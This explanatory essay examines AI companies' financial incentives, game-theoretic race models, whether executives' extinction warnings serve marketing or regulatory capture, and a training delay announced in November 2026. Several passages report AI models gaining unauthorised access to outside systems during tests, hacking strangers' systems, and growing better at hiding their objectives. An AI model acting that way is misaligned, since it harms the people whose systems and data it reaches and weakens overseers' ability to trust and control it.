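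Anthropic would not necessarily collapse if it skipped a generation of models. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the coming year's payments. Its contracts for computers also don't oblige it to train anything with them. It could use the machines to serve existing models or to study safety, and there would be buyers for the extra output. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- or fourfold. The commitments push Anthropic firmly towards selling AI, and they push it towards training more powerful models mainly because customers can switch to a rival that has a more powerful model.

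Anthropic's legal structure also gives it some room to slow down. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Trustees with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force the company to race, but suppliers and lenders can still demand their money.

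OpenAI has been losing more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that it took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, citing accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, up from $13 billion twelve months earlier. Its spending on compute is higher still. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

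The large cloud companies, which own most of the data centres, are even more exposed. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at those four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow within months. Forlini noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. If Anthropic slowed down, it would disappoint companies that had built data centres expecting it not to.

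### Predictable progress and unpredictable abilities

Investors will finance all this partly because of scaling laws. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that Amodei co-wrote, made this argument early, saying that scaling laws "de-risk" the investment. A developer can use them to work out in advance what a given improvement will cost. If something that customers will pay for gets better smoothly as the model's error falls, the developer can estimate the return too, giving investors a forecast that most speculative research can't offer.

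Specific abilities are much harder to predict than average performance. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8 percent of the time, and one with 175 billion was correct 80 percent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day.

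Some of the jump may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each of three digits right rose from 20 to 43 to 93 percent, the chance of getting all three right would rise from under 1 percent to 8 and then 80 percent. A researcher who had measured single digits might have anticipated the ability.

But researchers can miss a harmful ability if they don't know to measure it. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would commit another crime, though they think no language model should be used for this. The largest model they tried, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm built for the purpose. When the question mentioned race, the language model wrongly predicted reoffending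 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was lower, at 1.92, although COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for both groups. Some harms do grow predictably, such as the rudeness and abuse in the models' output, which increased smoothly with model size.

A developer can therefore be confident enough to spend billions on a model and still be afraid of what it will turn out to do.

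One weakness in the case for investment is that a lower error does not guarantee a profit. Profit also depends on what rivals charge, which no scaling law predicts. The sums were far smaller in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues described large models as much cheaper than big scientific projects such as the Large Hadron Collider, which cost $5 billion to build. Anthropic now spends about twice that on compute and infrastructure in a quarter.

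Even then, according to the paper, companies had motives besides money, including scientific curiosity and prestige, which helps a company recruit. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States began to announce models of similar size, well before anyone had earned much from them.

### Why a company might race towards a bad bet

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why a company that sincerely fears catastrophe might still keep developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are political scientists and economists at the University of Chicago's Harris School, and Polborn is at Vanderbilt University.

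Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, which brings an enormous reward. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it leads to "doom", a catastrophe that strikes every firm, whichever one caused it. A firm that slows down lowers the risk for everyone, but only that firm falls behind. As the number of firms grows, each therefore devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in doom.

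When the number of firms exceeds a threshold called the critical market size, AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they still race to build it. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that the others are racing and a firm that stays out will suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

Invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose the winner gains 100, doom costs every firm 300, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing doom. If n equal firms race, the expected value for each is

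(0.9 × 100) ÷ n − 0.1 × 300 = 90 ÷ n − 30

| Firms in the race | Expected value for each firm if all race | Expected value for one firm that quits while the rest race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +15 | −30 |
| 3 | 0 | −30 |
| 4 | −7.5 | −30 |
| 10 | −21 | −30 |

The critical market size in this example is three. If nobody built AGI, every firm would get zero, so four firms would all be better off if they all stopped. Yet each of the four does better by racing than by quitting alone. (The real model is more complicated, because the risk of doom depends on what the firms choose.)

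The expected loss from doom is 30 whether a firm races or quits, so it doesn't affect the choice. The firms would still race if doom were ten times worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about races in which the winner takes nearly everything. It uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which firms invest despite expecting a loss.

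The pressure to keep training makes it hard to infer what executives believe from what their companies do. A company would keep training whether its executives were terrified of AGI or thought it harmless. Support for regulation is ambiguous too. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that even a firm with no concern for the public good may want rules for the whole industry, because they would relieve it of the pressure to cut safety in order to keep up.

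In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a field smaller than the critical size, it also makes doom less likely, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety, but in a crowded field it makes doom more likely. A tax on compute could therefore make doom more likely where only a few firms compete. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious government project might also help by encouraging private firms to take more care, and so might a company's promise to slow down, if its rivals believe it.

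### What would break the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reason from assumptions and do not measure how real companies divide their budgets, so their conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions.

In the simplified example, one firm's departure does not reduce the danger. Quitting a four-firm race would make sense if it cut the chance of doom from 10 percent to below 2.5 percent. Few executives are likely to think their own company's departure would lower the risk that much, and one who considers their company the most careful in the field may expect its departure to raise the risk. Executives with large bills to pay have a financial incentive to believe this, but it could be true.

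A firm's own choices matter more when only two firms are competing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger rises as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the firms are level, both may pause while AI is only slightly too advanced to be safe, but race once it is far past that point. They may also race endlessly, even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI. According to the summary of such models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), low risk can sustain a perpetual race, high risk rules it out, and firms find restraint harder when they can hide what their AI can do. The size of the danger affects behaviour in these models because each firm can reduce the danger by slowing down.

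Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown very quickly, and followers can reproduce a leading model for a fraction of its original cost, so the assumption of an enormous prize for the winner does not describe today's market well. Recursive self-improvement might change this if it allowed a company with a small lead in AI research to keep widening it. People who expect that have the strongest reason both to fear AI and to want to reach recursive self-improvement first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes sharing the winner's gains, which would weaken the incentive to race.

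The race logic also holds only if the harm falls on everyone alike. Extinction would, but a company whose agents break into someone else's servers may face lawsuits and lose customers while its rivals carry on. The model therefore explains little about fraud, discrimination and most other present harms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment even where the danger is existential, because it would make recklessness expensive for the firm responsible.

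Speed and safety may not compete for the same money, either. A bank will not give an unreliable agent access to its accounts, so some safety work makes a model easier to sell. Ganguli and colleagues listed safety problems among the obstacles to releasing large models. But commercial pressure may only lead companies to fix faults that customers notice, and customers may never see the ones that matter most for loss of control.

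*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs themselves, arguing that racing is not in the racers' own interest because they overestimate what winning would bring and because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, a company or country that understood its position would hold back even without a treaty or law.

AI companies would still have reasons to hurry if they had fewer competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes the pressure to race to competition with rivals, a preference for earlier rewards, and the fact that much of the harm would fall on other people. A monopolist would have no rivals but could still be impatient and ignore risks to everyone else.

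Finally, the simple version of the race assumes that all the firms see the same danger. LeCun, who runs an AI company, does not fear that AI will cause extinction. A competitor who agrees with him has little reason to join a pact to slow down, even if the other firms are frightened.

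## Whether companies gain by warning about their own products

Commercial pressure can explain why a company that fears its own technology keeps training models, but not why it voices that fear in public. Tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes cause cancer, while leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI volunteer that their product might kill everyone. Critics have proposed three ways such warnings could benefit the companies. Another view is that financial incentives mostly push companies to play down danger.

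### Four claims and what they predict

The best-known claim is that warnings work as advertising. Serazio jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Marx argues that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors. Seymour, in Jacobin, calls the practice "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech's term for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Neither Serazio nor Seymour accuses anyone of lying. Serazio thinks a warning helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker means it to, and Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. If the claim is right, warnings should appear where companies raise money, and investors should reward them or at least not mind.

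Seymour also makes the second claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Marcus agrees and thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. If they are right, people who hear about extinction will worry less about discrimination or lost work.

The third claim is regulatory capture. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that fears about safety give moral cover to established companies that want rules that favour them. It borrows an old example from economics, in which Baptists and bootleggers both support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because it brings them customers. If the claim is right, companies that warn should be lobbying for binding rules, especially ones that small rivals cannot afford to follow.

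Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who campaigns for AI regulation, holds the fourth view. He wrote in a post that Axios quoted that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. If he is right, companies will fight binding rules while voicing support for safety, and will play down the danger when talking to people who could restrict them.

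### Warnings that came before the companies

Several AI executives mentioned the danger before they had any AI to sell, which they would have had no reason to do if they had invented it to sell AI. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a discussion held on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long argued that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Amodei was then a biologist with no job in technology, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. His proposals of September 2026 are consistent with those views.

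Musk and Altman also warned about AI early. Four nonprofits that sued the frontier developers in November 2026 collected statements by both men in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). In October 2014, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a private email that May, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

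This evidence is stronger for Amodei than for the other two. Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and his email was about starting an AI project. In 2015 he also predicted that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and added that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. Seymour notes that fear of what Google's DeepMind might do was part of the case for founding OpenAI. So fear was helping to attract money and staff before the company had a product.

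One account from inside OpenAI suggests that the fear was not always good for fundraising. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that OpenAI avert an arms race by building a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, in a *New Yorker* account quoted by Alexander, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept returning to how to raise more money. This is Hedley's memory of a colleague he disagreed with, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders saw safety mainly as a sales technique.

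The early record rules out the idea that these leaders made up their fears to sell a product, but it cannot show whether they warn more often when doing so helps their companies. Researchers could settle that by counting each company's warnings before and after it raises money and comparing them with warnings from people who have no need to raise money.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is a good test of the advertising claim because it is both a sales document and a legal one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned of existential risk and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. Anthropic wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to catch it. It added that it may become less able to measure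 how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. The company also warned that a catastrophe could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight.

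The length of the warnings is a poor measure of how afraid a company is, although it attracted attention. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not known for predicting catastrophe, used 50,400. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that Anthropic gave 93 of 335 pages to risk and SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250.

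American investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, but they rarely have grounds to complain that it listed too many. A cautious lawyer would therefore list human extinction as a risk even if the executives thought it very unlikely, and a sentence about what AI "could" do is almost impossible to prove false. Anthropic's account of the break-ins is better evidence of candour because it is specific, embarrassing and checkable, and the company would be in trouble if it had misdescribed them.

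The founders' letter is the part of the prospectus that most resembles advertising. In it, they wrote that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", that anything so powerful can therefore be used for ill as well as good, and that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay observes that Anthropic presented its stock-market listing as a step towards reducing the risks. Much as Serazio and Seymour would predict, danger in the letter is a sign of the product's power and a reason to buy shares in Anthropic instead of a careless company.

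Bhaskar Chakravorti, who studies global business, makes a different complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He objects that those 69,800 words include little about the risks to everyone else, and he proposes a second prospectus addressed to the public. His objection fits the fourth view. Even a company that warns freely may mainly describe risks to its shareholders.

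Whether investors like the warnings is unclear. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic must weigh the public benefit against profit. The warnings did not stop the listing in November. Serazio similarly notes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others called for an immediate moratorium on more powerful AI. But revenue also grew enormously over the same period, so investors may have bought AI shares for the revenue and disregarded the warnings. Separating the two effects would require comparing companies with similar products and finances, only some of which issued warnings.

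### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or described its benefits. Participants then rated how much various dangers worried them.

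Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Random assignment matters because a simple opinion poll might only have found that anxious people worry about both.

Hoes, one of the University of Zurich researchers, concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured what people felt soon after reading a few headlines, and people can report strong concern about several dangers at once. Legislatures have limited time, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. If extinction displaces discrimination there, surveys of public worry would miss it. The experiments therefore don't rule out Seymour's objection as it applies to legislatures and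 newspapers, but he would need evidence about what legislators and editors actually do.

Warnings about extinction may also not hold the public's attention well enough to work as a distraction. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper about how campaigners should talk about AI, reports that messages centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs. A company that wanted to distract the public from job losses could do so better by talking about medical cures than by predicting extinction.

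### The rules companies lobby for

Lobbying is a better test of the capture claim, because it shows which rules a company is willing to spend money and favours on. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company seeking capture through strict rules would support such audits, since they are the sort of expense that only a large company can bear. OpenAI's conduct fits the fourth view much better. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company was preparing a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which governments did not yet require. Because the policy would be voluntary, though, OpenAI could withdraw it, which it could not do with a law.

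Political donations from the AI industry have gone to both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and started with more than $100 million. Its first target was Bores, so he is not a neutral source. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safeguards on AI.

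Anthropic also backed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In a public reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei said that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, when doing so was politically dangerous. Someone who suspects regulatory capture could reply that a safety leader naturally wants its rivals to meet its own standards, but the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic itself, and mostly exclude the start-ups that a scheme to shut out rivals would target.

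The critic was Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. He listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that were hard to reconcile with its warnings. Two of the nine concerned lobbying.

The first was a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked. By Calvin's account, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI policy, found the draft stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. If he is right, a company could use public alarm to win a national law that is acceptable to it and that replaces stricter state laws. It could capture regulation this way without shutting out any rivals.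 The federal framework with "consistent" requirements that Altman wants could have the same effect.

The second was a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had hacked strangers' systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from the letter. A company known for its warnings had played down its own accidents to the people best placed to regulate it.

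Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better. A month after the leaked draft bill became public, he called for a law that would let the government stop a company from releasing a model or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The change may show that Anthropic responds to criticism, but it is unclear what the company would have asked for if the draft had stayed private.

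### When warnings bring lawsuits

Executives who warn can also create trouble for themselves. On 12 November 2026, the four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

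The plaintiffs rely heavily on the executives' own words. They cite Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and the statement about insurers from an amended prospectus that Anthropic had filed two days earlier. They then write that the companies "are not wrong". Such statements would make it awkward for Amodei to say that he had not expected AI to be dangerous, whereas a tobacco company could tell a court that it had doubted the link to cancer.

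The warnings may still add little to the companies' liability. The plaintiffs also describe agents that tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Incidents like these would invite lawsuits even if no executive had warned about AI. Meta is also a defendant, although the strongest warning the plaintiffs quote from Mark Zuckerberg is that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" about safety and control. The court has not ruled on any of this, so nobody yet knows how much the warnings will add to the companies' liability.

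A second group of plaintiffs objects to the companies' promises to slow down. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a case that four subscribers to AI services filed on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal to compete less when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared, and that this deal lowers the value of a subscription. President Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation, has described efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy".

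The subscribers have a point about motive, since a joint slowdown would relieve the companies of competitive pressure whether or not their leaders are afraid. Amodei knew of the legal problem and had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that they did not need to wait for one.

### Alexander's rebuttal

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander calls it "clearly false" that companies warn about AI for marketing, distraction or regulatory capture. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the executives were warning about AI long before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

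He supports the first with the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He describes most of them as academics without company ties. Their answers show that people with nothing to sell take the danger seriously. But the survey, like the earlier round, does not report frontier staff separately, so it cannot show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as frontier staff.

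His second argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks Amodei made up his fears for profit, but few of the critics he is answering think that. Serazio and Seymour are concerned with what warnings do, so they can accept every date in Alexander's history. A doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment and owns the clinic that provides it still profits from recommending it. Warnings could even benefit companies without anyone planning it. If investors and recruits prefer founders who describe AI as world-changing and dangerous, those founders will end up running the largest companies, however honest they are.

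The third argument has some merit, since companies that call their own product a threat to humanity invite regulation, lawsuits and public hostility. But the warnings can have these drawbacks and still benefit a company overall, and a company can repeat what has worked before without a secret plan. Regulatory capture doesn't require a plot either. Anthropic's leaders could be truly frightened, want a law, and draft one that happens to suit Anthropic.

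Alexander's case is strongest against the claim that the warnings are a distraction, though for a reason he does not give. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support him on this point better than anything his essay says about what executives believed in 2013.

### Cheap and costly signals

If a warning can be both sincere and profitable, readers will not learn much about the speaker from hearing more warnings. Economists distinguish signals that anyone can send from signals worth sending only for someone who means them. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this difference matters.

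Suppose there are 100 sincere firms, which fear catastrophe and would give up profit to avoid it, and 100 strategic firms, which care only about profit. Someone picks a firm at random, so the odds that it is sincere are even. If 90 percent of sincere firms and 60 percent of strategic firms issue warnings, then 150 firms warn and 90 of them are sincere:

P(sincere, given a warning) = 90 ÷ (90 + 60) = 60%

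Now suppose that 30 percent of sincere firms make an expensive sacrifice for safety and only 5 percent of strategic firms do. That makes 35 firms, of which 30 are sincere:

P(sincere, given a sacrifice) = 30 ÷ (30 + 5) ≈ 86%

The warning raises the estimate that a firm is sincere by 10 points, and the sacrifice raises it by 36, even though most sincere firms never make the sacrifice. The sacrifice has the larger effect because sincere firms are 6 times as likely as insincere ones to make it, but only 1.5 times as likely to issue the warning. An observer who starts out more suspicious would end up with a lower estimate in either case.

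| What the firm does | Share of sincere firms | Share of strategic firms | Chance it is sincere, starting from 50% | Chance it is sincere, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Makes a costly sacrifice | 30% | 5% | 86% | 60% |
| Makes no sacrifice | 70% | 95% | 42% | 16% |

The percentages are invented, but the bottom row fits what we would expect in a race. Sincere firms also keep training, so a firm that makes no sacrifice looks only a little worse than before.

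Amodei gave Calvin his own list of things he said had been good for safety and expensive for Anthropic. It included strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Few firms acting strategically would start a dispute with such a large customer, although the dispute is better evidence about Anthropic's views on surveillance and weapons than about its views on extinction. Mowshowitz accepts that the items were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

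Amodei calls his own strategy a "Race to the Top". In his November 2026 essay, he explains that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes attract customers. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This may be an excellent way to spread good habits through an industry. But the better it works, the more profitable safety measures become and the more likely a purely strategic firm is to adopt them, so adopting them is weaker evidence that a firm is sincere.

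### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay looks like a costly signal. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

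Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the path to very powerful AI. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, roughly 6 percent of its length, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. One reason the effect is small is that Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods that can be applied to the later run.

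That estimate measures the benefit to the world, but a signal's credibility depends on how much the sender gives up. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, launching it six weeks late would forgo roughly $1.6 billion. That would be a serious sacrifice even if the delay hardly slowed the arrival of dangerous AI. But the one-fifth increase is a guess, and Anthropic could recover part of the money by using the idle chips to serve customers.

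Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Investors did not act as if they had lost billions. They may have expected the delay to cost little, or welcomed a lower chance of disaster. They may also have been reacting to something else, since the shares had fallen below $83 a week earlier. One morning's trading is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

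Outsiders also cannot easily check why the run started late. A company whose chips or data were not ready could present an ordinary delay as an act of conscience. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but the possibility makes a delay weaker evidence. If 20 percent of strategic firms would announce such a delay, rather than 5 percent, an observer starting from even odds should end up at 60 percent, the same as after a warning. Evaluators with access to the company's internal plans could restore much of the delay's value as evidence by confirming the reason for it.

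A commitment made in advance would be harder to fake. Calvin says Anthropic used to have one, but the latest version of its safety policy dropped its promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. However, Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. That is a bigger sacrifice than moving a date, because those researchers are scarce.

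Anthropic's other new measure should cause a longer delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new generation of models, but it is not much longer because researchers keep using the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.

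In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In a scathing follow-up, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85, implying that the proposal would slow development much less than he had first suggested.

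Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic has accepted for itself. A sincere company would have good reason to ask for a longer wait than it observes on its own, since waiting that long alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead. But a strategic company would make the same request, because it risks little by proposing a limit that Congress may never pass.

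## How employment, pay and self-selection shape the views of company staff

In older industries, scientists who worked for a company tended to see less danger in its products than other scientists did. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to show the opposite pattern, saying publicly that AI could kill everyone. The most likely reason is that these companies, especially Anthropic, recruited people who already feared AI. Pay and colleagues may still have influenced what those people decided to do about the danger.

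### Chemicals, nuclear waste and drugs

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, gave a questionnaire to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They also had somewhat more confidence in animal tests as a general guide to human health. But when the questionnaire described such a test that had found evidence of cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to people.

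This looks like motivated reasoning, in which people demand more evidence for conclusions they don't want. Industry toxicologists might also know more about chemicals that cause cancer in rats for reasons that don't apply to humans. Neil and colleagues thought the differences between employers arose because the science was ambiguous and left plenty of room for judgement. The science of AI catastrophe leaves even more room for judgement.

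Later surveys found a similar pattern in other countries. In *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, British toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities did. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian study, found that toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their gender and general outlook as well as their employer.

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Those in universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the difference by employer did not depend on field.

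The sample appears to come from *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991), which surveyed members of a national scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico. The reported response rates were 67 and 75 percent, compared with 15 percent in the AI Impacts survey, so non-response is less of a worry. Federal scientists had no profits to protect, but the federal government had produced nuclear waste and needed somewhere to put it. An employer's mission may therefore affect its scientists' judgement as much as its income does.

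Medical studies are more likely to favour a product when its manufacturer pays for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored ones would.

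The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks and better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment, so careless methods do not explain the difference. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often. A manufacturer can run a careful trial and still compare its drug with a weak alternative, or describe a modest result generously.

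Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality on whether products worked and low on papers' conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show a difference in either direction. Their review is therefore much better evidence that companies overstate benefits than that they understate dangers.

### Compared with whom?

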